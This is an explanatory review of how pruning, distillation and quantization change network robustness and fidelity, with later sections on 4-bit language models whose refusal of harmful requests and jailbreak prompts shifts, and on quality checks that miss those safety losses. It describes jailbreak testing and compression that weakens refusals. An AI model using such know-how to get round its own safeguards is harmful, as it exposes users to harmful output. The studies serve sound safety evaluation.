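*Fine-tuning* starts from a trained network. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained each network for 160 epochs (passes through the training data), removed the smallest weights all at once, and trained the rest for 40 more epochs. They kept the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, at its low final value, so the remaining weights changed only slightly.

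*Gradual pruning* removes weights while the network is still learning. If s is the final share of weights to remove and p is the fraction of the pruning schedule completed, the share removed so far is s(1 − (1 − p)³). If the target is 95%, then 83% of the weights are gone halfway through the schedule. This process never produces a finished, unpruned network to compare with the pruned one.

*Weight rewinding* comes from Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can reach about the same accuracy when trained alone. The procedure trains the network fully, removes the smallest 20% of its weights, resets the others to the values they had early in training, and trains again. Thirteen rounds leave about 5.5% of the weights.

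*Learning-rate rewinding* follows the same cycle but keeps the trained values of the surviving weights. It resets only the learning-rate schedule to its early stage, so each round of retraining begins with large steps again.

*Edge-popup* starts with a random network and leaves its weights untrained. It uses the training data to choose which weights to remove, until the remaining network classifies images well. *Biprop* does the same and also reduces each remaining weight to one of two values.

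### What the comparison found

Diffenderfer and colleagues applied the six methods to five network designs from the VGG and ResNet families, removing 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the weights. They ran every combination five times, producing 750 pruned networks. They trained all the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its ordinary test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to those images. For comparison, they also trained each design five times as a *dense* network, meaning one with all its weights.

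Fine-tuning and gradual pruning reduced robustness, especially when they removed most of the weights. Both kinds of rewinding moderately improved accuracy and robustness. Edge-popup and biprop often improved robustness more, even where ordinary accuracy fell slightly, but they needed a large starting network when pruning was heavy.

The table shows the percent accuracy of ResNet-18 in further runs without data augmentation. The dense network scored 95.1% on clean images and 73.7% on corrupted ones.

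| Method | Clean, 80% removed | Corrupted, 80% removed | Clean, 95% removed | Corrupted, 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.6 | 73.6 | 93.4 | 68.0 |
| Gradual pruning | 94.3 | 73.0 | 93.9 | 73.0 |
| Weight rewinding | 94.9 | 74.4 | 95.1 | 74.3 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6 | 75.7 | 95.7 | 75.6 |
| Edge-popup, same share from every layer | 93.7 | 76.7 | 94.0 | 73.1 |
| Edge-popup, shares free to vary | 94.4 | 74.4 | 92.7 | 73.4 |
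| Biprop, same share from every layer | 93.7 | 76.1 | 93.8 | 73.8 |
| Biprop, shares free to vary | 94.1 | 74.3 | 92.1 | 73.4 |

Learning-rate rewinding has the clearest advantage. It gained about two points on corrupted images at both pruning levels and did slightly better on clean ones. Weight rewinding gained less than a point, which could be due to chance, since the figure is an average of three runs. Edge-popup's best result was a three-point gain at 80% pruning, but the gain disappeared at 95%.

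The supposedly unsuitable methods also differ from each other. At 95%, fine-tuning lost 5.7 points on corrupted images and 1.7 on clean ones, which is the hidden loss that Hooker and Liebenwein warned about. Gradual pruning lost 0.7 points on corrupted images and 1.2 on clean ones, so in this case the clean score did not understate the loss on corrupted images.

All these differences are small compared with the effect of training on altered images. AugMix, a form of data augmentation, raised the dense network's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. Learning-rate rewinding added about another half a point.

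### Robustness at every frequency

The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C cover only some spatial frequencies. Noise changes from one pixel to the next, for example, while fog varies slowly across a picture. A pruning method might happen to suit the frequencies in the benchmark and fail on others. Diffenderfer and colleagues therefore added artificial wave patterns to the test images, one frequency at a time:

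X′ = X + rεU.

X is the original image, U is a wave pattern of a single frequency, r is randomly +1 or −1, and ε, set to 3, 4 or 6, controls the strength. A heat map shows the measured error rate for every frequency, with broad waves at the center and fine ripples at the edges.

For Conv8, a VGG-style network with 80% of its weights removed, edge-popup and biprop reduced errors at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 points at some. Rewinding gave mild to moderate improvements over much of the range. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning made the network worse at more frequencies than the other methods, by up to 10 points. So the ranking of methods doesn't depend on which frequencies the benchmark includes, although wave patterns are a kind of corruption, and this test doesn't cover new cameras or new kinds of scene.

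### Rewinding, repetition or just more training?

Diffenderfer and colleagues also modified fine-tuning one change at a time until it became learning-rate rewinding, using a ResNet-18 with 95% of its weights removed. With longer fine-tuning, accuracy on corrupted images was 70.9%. Rewinding the learning rate raised it to 72.6%, still below the dense network's 73.7%. Accuracy reached 75% only when they spread the pruning over four or more rounds.

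Repeated rounds therefore seem to matter more than rewinding. But every round also adds training. With their settings, thirteen rounds take about 2,084 epochs, compared with 160 for the dense network. Training a dense network for the same fourteen cycles without pruning it would show whether the gain comes from pruning or from the extra training. Without that control, the results show that a heavily pruned network can be as robust as an ordinary dense one, as hypothesized, but they are weaker evidence that removing weights improves robustness.

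Another, smaller mismatch is that the rewound networks used the standard ResNet-18, while the dense ones used a variant that Diffenderfer and colleagues found to be more accurate and robust. This probably put the rewound networks at a disadvantage, so it doesn't explain the gain.

### Mixed results from later lottery tickets

Later studies of lottery tickets have found both gains and losses. In *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization*, Jordao, de Araújo and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers from two ResNets before any training. They tested seven of the smaller networks on corrupted images and on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten classes. On corrupted images, the changes from the dense network ranged from −0.16 to +3.73 points and averaged about +1.3. On the new photographs, they ranged from −1.95 to +1.75 and averaged about −0.1. The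 smaller networks did worse than the dense network in 5 of the 14 comparisons, and the researchers found no pattern in the failures. Seven networks is a small sample, but there is no sign in these results that gains on corrupted images carry over to new photographs.

The closest recent check on the 2021 results is less favorable. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, trained a dense ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removed its smallest weights in a single step, reset the rest to their initial random values and trained again. With half the weights removed, the pruned network matched the dense one on both clean and corrupted images. With 80% removed, its accuracy was 0.16 points lower than the dense network's on clean images but 1.57 points lower on corrupted ones (64.14% versus 65.71%). In another set of runs, which used all 15 kinds of corruption instead of four, the gap on corrupted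 images at 80% removal was 1.15 points.

Results for other networks varied. At 80%, a ResNet-34 ticket gained 0.54 points on corrupted images, while a ticket from the much smaller WideResNet-28-2 lost 3.54. That loss fits Diffenderfer and colleagues' claim about spare capacity.

Kim's results also differ from the 2021 ranking of methods. Plain pruning followed by fine-tuning did about as well as the tickets on corrupted images, and often better. On WideResNet-28-2 it scored 64.12%, compared with 61.67% for the ticket.

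Kim's later result doesn't directly refute the finding by Diffenderfer and colleagues, because Kim's main tickets came from one round of pruning and were reset to their initial weights. Diffenderfer and colleagues rewound to a point early in training and found that a single round was not enough. Kim's result does show that being called a lottery ticket doesn't guarantee that a network is robust. Learning-rate rewinding over many rounds, the strongest method in 2021, still lacks a close replication that also controls for the amount of training.

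Some work reports that pruning helps against deliberate attacks, which differ from distribution shift. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning can only improve a certified bound on how far an attacker can disturb a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). This is not very surprising, since a network with no weights left would give the same output whatever the attacker did. Loss of task performance limits how much a controller can usefully be pruned. In simulated walking tasks, one controller kept its performance up to about 70% pruning, while another's collapsed past 50%.

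### Pruning, distillation and quantization compared

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) compared pruning with other kinds of simplification in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*. They used Office-31, a collection of pictures of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. They trained networks on pictures from one source and tested them on the other two.

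The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-50 and for smaller networks with 11.19 million weights, a little under half as many.

| Network | Accuracy on the training source | Accuracy on the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.62 | 76.64 |
| ResNet-50 with filters pruned | 89.29 | 61.79 |
| ResNet-18 distilled from ResNet-50 | 93.16 | 68.58 |
| ResNet-18 trained normally | 91.02 | 68.76 |

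The distilled network did far better than the pruned one on new sources, and Shen and colleagues conclude that distillation is the more robust method. But an ordinary ResNet-18 did just as well without a teacher, so the gap may be due more to pruning's weakness here than to distillation's strength. The starting points may also have been unequal, because each student started from weights already trained on ImageNet, while Shen and colleagues describe retraining the pruned networks "from scratch". If that means from random weights, the pruned networks had at most a few thousand pictures to learn from.

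The distilled network is also a clear case of a good test score hiding a loss. It slightly outscored its teacher on the training source but did eight points worse on the others. (The scores on the training source are rough, because the test sets were small. The one for the SLR camera held about 50 pictures.)

Quantization held up best. Storing weights and internal signals as 8-bit integers lowered the scores of five ResNets by an average of about 1.2 points on new sources and about 1.5 points on the training source, so there was no sign of extra damage under the shift. The quantized networks used a quarter of the original memory. Shen and colleagues did not test 4-bit or 2-bit versions, where rounding is much coarser.

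Shen and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 pruned to 4.51 million weights scored 66.24% on new sources, while a ResNet-152 pruned to the same size scored 20.06%. This can be consistent with the advice to start with a large network, because the ResNet-152 had lost 92% of its weights and the ResNet-18 only 60%. When Diffenderfer and colleagues removed the same percentage of weights from networks of different sizes, the larger ones did better. Another difference is that Shen and colleagues removed whole filters, which is coarser than removing single weights.

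### A robust network need not be a faithful copy

The main objection to this case is that a gain in robustness is still a change in behavior. In Diffenderfer and colleagues' runs, the dense ResNet-18 misclassified 26.3% of corrupted images, while the version pruned by learning-rate rewinding, with 95% of its weights removed, misclassified 24.4%. Given these error rates, the two networks must disagree on at least 1.9% of those images and could disagree on up to 50.7%.

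The objection is stronger for methods that inherit little or nothing from a trained network. Edge-popup and biprop start from random weights, so they have no original to copy. Weight rewinding uses the trained network only to choose which weights to keep, then retrains those weights from their values near the start of training. The result is better described as a new network with a related structure.

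Kim's measurements support this. Kim considered a system that accepts a network's confident answers and sends the rest to a person for review. Kim set the cutoff so that the dense network would send about 10% of images for review, then swapped in a pruned network without changing the cutoff. At 80% pruning, the ticket changed the decision to accept or review on 8.47% of test images, while a network with the same surviving connections but fresh random starting weights changed it on 8.87%. At 50% pruning, the ticket changed slightly more decisions than the randomly restarted network, 8.29% against 8.05%. Going back to the dense network's own starting weights therefore made the ticket's decisions hardly any closer to the dense network's.

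In a companion experiment that separates robustness from fidelity more directly, Kim removed 80% of a ResNet-18's weights in several ways, then measured the pruned networks' accuracy on corrupted images and how often their labels differed from the dense network's on clean images. "Staged pruning" removes weights in several steps after training.

| Network | Accuracy on corrupted images | Disagreement on clean images |
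|---|---|---|
| Dense | 72.24 | 0 |
| Lottery ticket | 71.32 | 4.44 |
| One-step pruning and fine-tuning | 71.05 | 1.71 |
| Staged pruning and fine-tuning | 71.56 | 1.58 |

The three pruned networks scored within about half a point of each other on corrupted images, so robustness gives no strong reason to prefer any of them. However, the ticket disagreed with the dense network more than twice as often as the other two did, which makes it the worst of the three as a proxy for the dense network.

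However, fine-tuning does not always preserve more of the dense network's decisions. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, which had already been trained on a larger image collection, Kim's ticket changed 9.69% of the accept-or-review decisions, while the fine-tuned network changed 11.74%. This ticket was reset to pretrained weights instead of random ones, which may have kept it closer to the dense network. Despite the changed decisions, it was more accurate than the dense network on both clean images and images with added noise.

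The objection does not fully apply to learning-rate rewinding, which starts from the original's trained weights. Repeated retraining may change those weights a lot, although Liebenwein and colleagues' pruned networks still resembled the originals after similar retraining. It is an open question how much networks pruned with learning-rate rewinding differ from their originals on corrupted images.

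Diffenderfer and colleagues cite a theorem that a random network twice as deep as a given trained network, and sufficiently wider, very probably contains a two-valued subnetwork whose outputs differ from the trained network's by no more than a chosen error ε. Such a copy would preserve the original's failures along with its successes. But the theorem only shows that the copy exists. Edge-popup and biprop search for a subnetwork that gets the labels right, and they don't favor one that makes the same mistakes as the original.

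### An experiment that would answer both questions

One experiment could measure both robustness and fidelity. Researchers would start with finished dense networks and apply fine-tuning, both kinds of rewinding and quantization to each, aiming for the same clean accuracy. The controls would be a dense copy that gets the same extra training without pruning and a separately trained dense network. The researchers would then test all the networks on the same clean images, corrupted images and photographs from new sources, and compare each network's answers with those of its original, image by image.

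Suppose the original and a pruned version classify 1,000 foggy photographs as follows.

| Outcome | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 700 |
| Only the original right | 40 |
| Only the pruned version right | 60 |
| Both wrong, same label | 150 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 50 |

The pruned version is more robust, with 76% accuracy against the original's 74%. The two agree on 85% of the photographs, but the figure that matters for using the pruned version as a proxy is the share of the original's mistakes it repeats, which is only 58% (150 of 260).

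The controls would help interpret that 58%. If the dense copy with extra training repeated about as many of the original's mistakes, the training would be enough to explain the change, and pruning would have added little. If the separately trained network repeated about as many, the pruned version would predict the original's failures no better than a network that had never shared its weights. Kim's study already has much of this design, including pruned networks paired with their own dense originals, but it measures disagreement only on clean images.

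## Whether quantized language models change by more than noise

Developers often store language models at 4 bits per weight, more coarsely than the 8-bit image classifiers that held up well in Shen and colleagues' tests. As Singh's comparisons showed, a quantized model can score exactly as well as its original yet get different questions right. These changed answers may mean that quantization alters a model's behavior, or they may be close calls that any small disturbance would have tipped. (Knowledge that developers tried to remove from a model can also return after quantization, which is a separate problem.)

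In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than 2% but 5–16% of answers flipped, according to Rath and Maliakkal's *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026).

A much larger study of social bias, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), compared ten chat models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of questions and conversations. In one set of conversations, 21% of replies changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse, even where the overall bias score had not changed significantly. Overall scores changed significantly in 11.4% of comparisons, after correction for the number of tests, and they rose about as often as they fell.

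Bias changed more for some groups than the averages suggest. In one version of a small Qwen model, biased answers about men rose by 18.6%, and in one version of a larger Qwen model, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1%. These are the most extreme results from many combinations of model, method and group, so chance probably exaggerated them.

To interpret flips like these, we need to know how many would occur after a change too small to matter. The 8-bit models in Hua and colleagues' study provide a rough baseline. About 2% of their bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9–13% under the 4-bit methods.

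### Flips and net shift

The *net shift* is the change in an overall rate after flips in opposite directions cancel. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports counts showing that the net shift depends only loosely on the number of flips. Kaya sent 562 harmful requests to several chat models and their 4-bit versions. Each reply already began with a few compliant words, which makes refusal harder. Another language model judged whether the reply went on to supply harmful content.

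| Original's reply | 4-bit version's reply | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 120 | 68 |
| Harmful | Not harmful | 52 | 33 |
| Not harmful | Harmful | 52 | 68 |
| Not harmful | Not harmful | 338 | 393 |

The label on Llama's reply flipped for 104 requests, and the label on Qwen's flipped for 101. Llama's flips were split equally between the two directions, so both versions gave 172 harmful replies (30.6%). Qwen's harmful replies rose from 101 (18.0%) to 136 (24.2%), a net increase of 6.2 percentage points.

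Of Qwen's 101 label flips after quantization, 68 were toward harmful output. If each flip were equally likely to go in either direction, independently of the others, the expected number would be about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The observed number is about 3.5 standard deviations higher.

Frequent flips don't prove that a rate has changed, but they do make a real change harder to detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give an upper bound on the smallest shift that a test can reliably find:

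δ* ≤ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) √(ρ/m).

Here m is the number of items and ρ is the flip rate, the share of items on which the two versions disagree. The two z terms add up to about 2.8 for a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real shift 80% of the time. With 562 items and an 18% flip rate, the bound is 5 points. Detecting a one-point shift at the same flip rate would take about 14,000 items.

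Flips that cancel out in the accuracy score still matter to anyone who relies on individual answers. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which score replies so that developers can train or steer other language models. Storing one of these models at 4 bits reversed 3.99% of its choices between two replies but changed its accuracy by only 0.03 points.

### An 8-bit version as a baseline

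Kaya used 8-bit versions to measure how many labels flip when a model has barely changed. Each 8-bit version gave the original model's replies to harmless prompts almost the same likelihood as the original did, differing by at most 0.002 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). Randomness in the software wasn't a factor, since Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B each produced identical text in all 100 repeat runs.

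The 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B matched only 8%, 35% and 7% of their originals' replies token for token. The judged label flipped on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests, but the net shifts were small (+0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points) and none was significant.

The likely reason is that the models always output the highest-ranked token. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny disturbance can swap their order and so change the rest of the reply. If the model was close to both complying and refusing, this can switch it from one to the other.

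At 4 bits, flips roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. That is still close to what random sampling produces. When Kaya let the models choose tokens partly at random, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of labels, while an original run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. The increase was not significant for either model. Across repeated runs, however, Qwen's individual labels were less stable at 4 bits.

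The baseline can differ a lot between models. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), 8-bit storage switched one model between refusing and not refusing on 2% of prompts, and another on 12%. A report that quantization changed 10% of a model's answers therefore means little without a baseline for the same model and prompts.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya found two net shifts at 4 bits that exceeded the baseline. One was a rise in Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies (95% interval: 2.8 to 9.8 points). Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift on the same requests.

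The other appeared on 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. This time the models generated the openings of their responses themselves. The original Llama fulfilled 45.0% of the requests and its 4-bit version 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. Responses changed from compliance to refusal on 54 prompts and from refusal to compliance on 13. The 8-bit version's rate fell by 1.3 points, which was not significant.

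The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% for the original, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because Kaya had not planned it in advance.

Kaya had first noticed Llama's shift on 200 other prompts and then tested it on the 400 new ones. On the first set, 4-bit Qwen3-4B had also seemed to shift, scoring 10 points more compliant than its original, but on the new set the difference was 3.8 points and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

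The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is uncertain. It was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4, and 11.0 points by another safety classifier. The judge model tended to miss replies that had begun to comply when they reached the length limit. All three methods found a shift in the same direction.

Both shifts also depend on the kind of prompt. When Kaya combined the jailbreak prompts with a generic compliant opening, neither model shifted significantly. A developer who tested only this combination would have concluded that quantization had no effect.

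### Disturbances as large as the rounding error

Any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might push Qwen toward compliance and Llama toward refusal. To test this, Kaya computed the rounding error E = Ŵ − W, the rounded weights minus the originals, and altered it in several ways. Adding the unaltered E to the original weights at 16-bit precision reproduced both shifts, so 4-bit storage and its software did not cause them.

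*Shuffled* errors are the real rounding errors reassigned to different weights within each group of 64. *Gaussian* errors are random numbers scaled to match the overall size of the real errors in each row of a weight matrix. If the direction of a shift depended only on the size of the errors, both kinds would shift a model in the same direction as real rounding.

The *mirrored* version, W − E, keeps the size and pattern of the error but reverses every sign. If any disturbance to the weights tends to make the model refuse more, both E and −E should increase refusals. *Scaled* versions, W + aE, show whether the effect grows with the size of the error.

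The table gives net shifts in points and the likelihood lost in nats per token. The rows for shuffled and Gaussian errors are averages of three versions each.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Likelihood lost | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks fulfilled | Likelihood lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Shuffled | +0.6 | 0.167 | −4.8 | 0.067 |
| Gaussian | +0.2 | 0.161 | +2.5 | 0.064 |
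| Mirrored | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

The random versions averaged close to zero for both models, so the size of the error alone does not explain the shifts. Mirroring the error reversed the direction of the shift in both models, although neither mirrored result was significant on its own. Half the difference between the real and mirrored results estimates the part of the shift that depends on the error's sign, which is +4.6 points for Qwen and −7.0 for Llama. Half their sum estimates the part that doesn't, which is +1.6 points for Qwen and −3.3 for Llama. A general tendency to refuse more when disturbed could therefore account for up to a third of Llama's shift.

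The half-error version of Llama is the most worrying for anyone who relies on standard checks. It fulfilled jailbreaks 5.8 points less often, yet its loss of likelihood corresponds to only about a 0.5% rise in perplexity, which a developer would probably overlook.

Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error. That seems right, but some random errors also had large effects, which the averages hide. One shuffled version of Llama fulfilled 7.3 points fewer jailbreaks than the original, and one Gaussian version fulfilled 6.5 points more. Both intervals exclude zero. The six random versions have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real version is less than two standard deviations from their average. Qwen's real shift stands out more, at nearly three standard deviations.

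The shifts are therefore more than noise in the sense that they should recur on similar prompts. But real rounding may still act like any other arbitrary disturbance, each of which pushes a model in its own direction. Six random versions are too few to show whether real rounding errors have unusual effects for their size, but fifty per model would be enough.

Results for other formats are consistent with the idea that quantization disturbs models arbitrarily. Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit format, produced no significant net shift in either model, although it flipped 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, lowered Qwen's likelihood more than standard 4-bit rounding did but barely changed its rate of harmful replies. With the same format, Llama's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 16 points.

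Kaya tested only three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, and ran the full set of controls only on the two combinations of model and prompts that had shifted. In the main tests, each model gave one reply per prompt, cut off at 128 tokens. The judge was itself a 4-bit Qwen model, and Kaya was the only human labeler. The results show that such shifts can happen, but not how common they are among 4-bit models.

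### Which answers flip

A model's *margin* on a question is the gap between its score for the answer it gives and its score for the nearest alternative. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that quantization changes a margin m to roughly

m′ ≈ cm + b,

with c usually below one. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), this formula predicts flip rates for 16 language models. Kaya describes the study as finding that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise.

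Shrinking alone can't flip an answer, because 0.8 times a positive margin is still positive, but an offset can. With c = 0.8 and b = −0.4, a margin m becomes 0.8m − 0.4, which is negative for every m between 0 and 0.5. If m always measures the preference for refusing over complying, all those flips go toward compliance. Scatter around the line causes flips in both directions. A net shift therefore comes mainly from the offset, while flips that cancel out come mainly from the scatter. Smaller margins make both more likely.

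*Sirius-Tiamat* found that margins hardly shrank in a small network that makes decisions in a single pass: c stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 at 8, 6 and 5 bits. The scatter grew from 0.14 to 0.74 and the flip rate from 0.5% to 2.9%, which looks much more like added noise. But *HiFA4* (2026) found that 4-bit attention calculations narrowed margins even on questions that every version answered correctly. Whether margins shrink may depend on the network and on which values are stored or computed at low precision. Reporting c, b and the scatter separately for each quantized version would make the studies comparable.

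Margins also explain why a quantized model can match its original on test data but agree with it less often elsewhere. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, only 4% of items like the network's own data had margins below one, compared with 59% of items from public collections. This is much of the reason the same rounding flipped more decisions on the public collections. Even if quantization disturbs every input equally, the quantized model will agree with the original less often where the original's margins are smaller.

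*QuantiBias* (2026) uses margins to explain why some behaviors seem unaffected. If the disturbance to a margin is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, an answer with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding error. For a margin of 2, the chance of a flip is 0.003% when σ is 0.5, 2.3% when σ is 1, and 16% when σ is 2. A behavior can therefore look stable at several levels of quantization and then change quickly.

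Measurements by Hua and colleagues also support the main prediction. Answers changed 10–20% of the time when the original model was very uncertain, but usually less than 2% of the time when it was confident. An earlier title of their study, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, makes a causal claim. They support it with an experiment in which extra training raised a model's uncertainty and made its answers flip more often, though they acknowledge that the training may have changed other things too.

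Rechecking uncertain answers would catch most flips at 4 bits but miss some confident ones. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of questions. Those questions contained at least 98% of the flips at 8 bits and 86–90% at 4 bits. One 4-bit version flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

The input also affects how much damage rounding does. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on the same web texts. The errors of paired methods had an average correlation of 0.82, so texts that one method handled badly were usually handled badly by the other too. This is compatible with Kaya's results, because the input can determine how large an error is while the particular rounding determines which way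 it shifts the answer.

### Which abilities fail first

Heavier damage seems more predictable. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks. Four kinds of damage were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers, and the other three were GPTQ and two pruning methods. They modeled the share of a task's above-chance score that survives as

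exp(−n·h),

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the task's fragility.

Tasks failed in a similar order under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order under compression as under random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875. Margins again helped explain the order, since tasks on which the undamaged model had small margins tended to fail first.

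This seems to conflict with Kaya's finding that random errors did not reproduce the effects of rounding. But Wang and Bagci measured how soon accuracy falls as damage increases, and accuracy on a task the model does well has little room to rise, whereas a refusal rate can rise or fall. Quantization may therefore damage abilities in much the same order as random noise, even if we can't use noise to predict whether a slightly damaged model will refuse more or less.

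Even for short answers, GPTQ was an exception, as the order under it barely carried over from one model to another (median correlation 0.095). On longer tasks such as coding and multistep reasoning, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their expected place, fewer than Wang and Bagci had predicted.

Within a task, models tended to lose facts with rare answers first. Hooker and colleagues similarly claimed that pruning sacrifices accuracy on unusual images, but here the pattern also appeared under quantization and random damage. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that broad academic knowledge survived better than specialized knowledge about characters, with a modest gap under quantization that grew larger under pruning.

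### Does a larger model tolerate more?

Studies disagree about whether larger models change less when quantized. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, which covers more than 1,500 quantized models, reports that larger models and models trained on less text degrade less. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* also finds fewer flips in larger models. Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models in bias tests, even between models with 0.5 billion and 14 billion weights.

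Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, argue that larger models can be worse at compensating for removed parts. They studied the attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They removed enough of these heads to lower the correct name's lead in the model's raw scores by 0.5 units. Other parts of the network made up the whole loss in a model with 410 million weights, but a loss of 0.38 units remained in one with 12 billion.

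They saw a similar trend when they quantized only these heads, but they did not quantize whole models. Their experiment measures how much of a given amount of damage reaches the output, whereas the results of whole-model studies also depend on how much damage quantization does. Rounding might do less damage inside a large model even if the model compensates for less of it.

The amount of training also complicates the comparison. Gupta and colleagues' main models all trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had the least text per weight. One could separate these effects by fully quantizing the same models and measuring both the damage to the retrieval heads and the change in the final answers. Repeating this at several stages of training would show how much of any advantage comes from size.

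### Quality checks that miss a change

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality before they test its safety, if they test safety at all. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine versions, a score for similarity to reference texts fell by less than 2 points or rose, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ.

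The most extreme case is a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusals fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. That rise is large enough to suggest that the model changed, so a check for quality changes in either direction would have caught it. The same check would have missed the change in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusals fell by 21 points while its quality score stayed the same.

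Measurements inside the network gave no better warning. Kadadekar tried four, including one based on the direction in a model's internal states associated with refusal, and none separated the versions with hidden losses from the others. Kaya found that the two models whose behavior changed under 4-bit rounding also moved along that direction as expected, but the same movement appeared in versions and settings where behavior had not changed.

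Quantization, like pruning, can increase bias more than one would expect from the rise in perplexity. Rath and Maliakkal quantized three models and tested them on the 12,148 ambiguous questions from their pruning study. At 3 bits, Mistral-7B's perplexity was 10.2% higher than the original model's, and it chose a stereotype at least once on 17.7% of the questions where the original never had.

The 17.7% figure starts from questions on which the number of stereotyped answers could only rise, so it can't show a net shift. The comparable figures for Mistral were 0.9% at 8 bits and 5.6% at 4 bits, so the effect grows well beyond the 8-bit baseline. Across the three models, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% at 3 bits, a net shift toward stereotypes even though the models gave fewer stereotyped answers on questions where they had always given them before.

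Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, gave models two written procedures, asked for the exact steps of one, and counted the steps in the answer that did not belong to it. Such errors matter when a model carries out instructions as an agent. They compressed the models mainly by low-rank truncation, which replaces each weight matrix with the product of two thinner matrices that keep only its strongest directions.

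The truncated Mistral-7B had only 6.9% higher perplexity than the original but made 1.73 more wrong steps per request. A pruned version with 17.6% higher perplexity made no more wrong steps than the original. Quantization passed at moderate strength, but when Kennedy and Kennedy quantized the model more heavily, it made slightly more wrong steps. As in Kaya's experiments, the structure of the error mattered more than the overall damage.

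The evidence that models can pass the usual checks and still fail this way is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Kennedy and Kennedy treat a 15% rise in perplexity as the acceptable limit, and only Mistral clearly failed while below it. The truncated Qwen3-8B was at 17%, and Llama-3.1-8B failed only at 29%. The count of "invented" steps also includes steps copied from the other procedure, so some may be mix-ups between the two documents. Repeating the test with only one procedure shown to the model would separate mix-ups from real inventions.

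### Why studies of refusal disagree

*QuantiBias* reports that refusal does not weaken as precision falls, because training gives models wide margins on openly harmful requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) finds that refusal falls by an average of 3.6 points at 4 bits across eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, and rises slightly at 8 bits. Kaya finds two significant shifts, in opposite directions, and Kadadekar reports losses of up to 68 points.

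Margins could explain some of this disagreement. Jailbreaks and compliant openings push a model toward the boundary between refusing and complying, where small disturbances are most likely to change its response. Small models may also have narrower margins. But wide margins can't explain Kadadekar's results, which include large losses on openly harmful requests.

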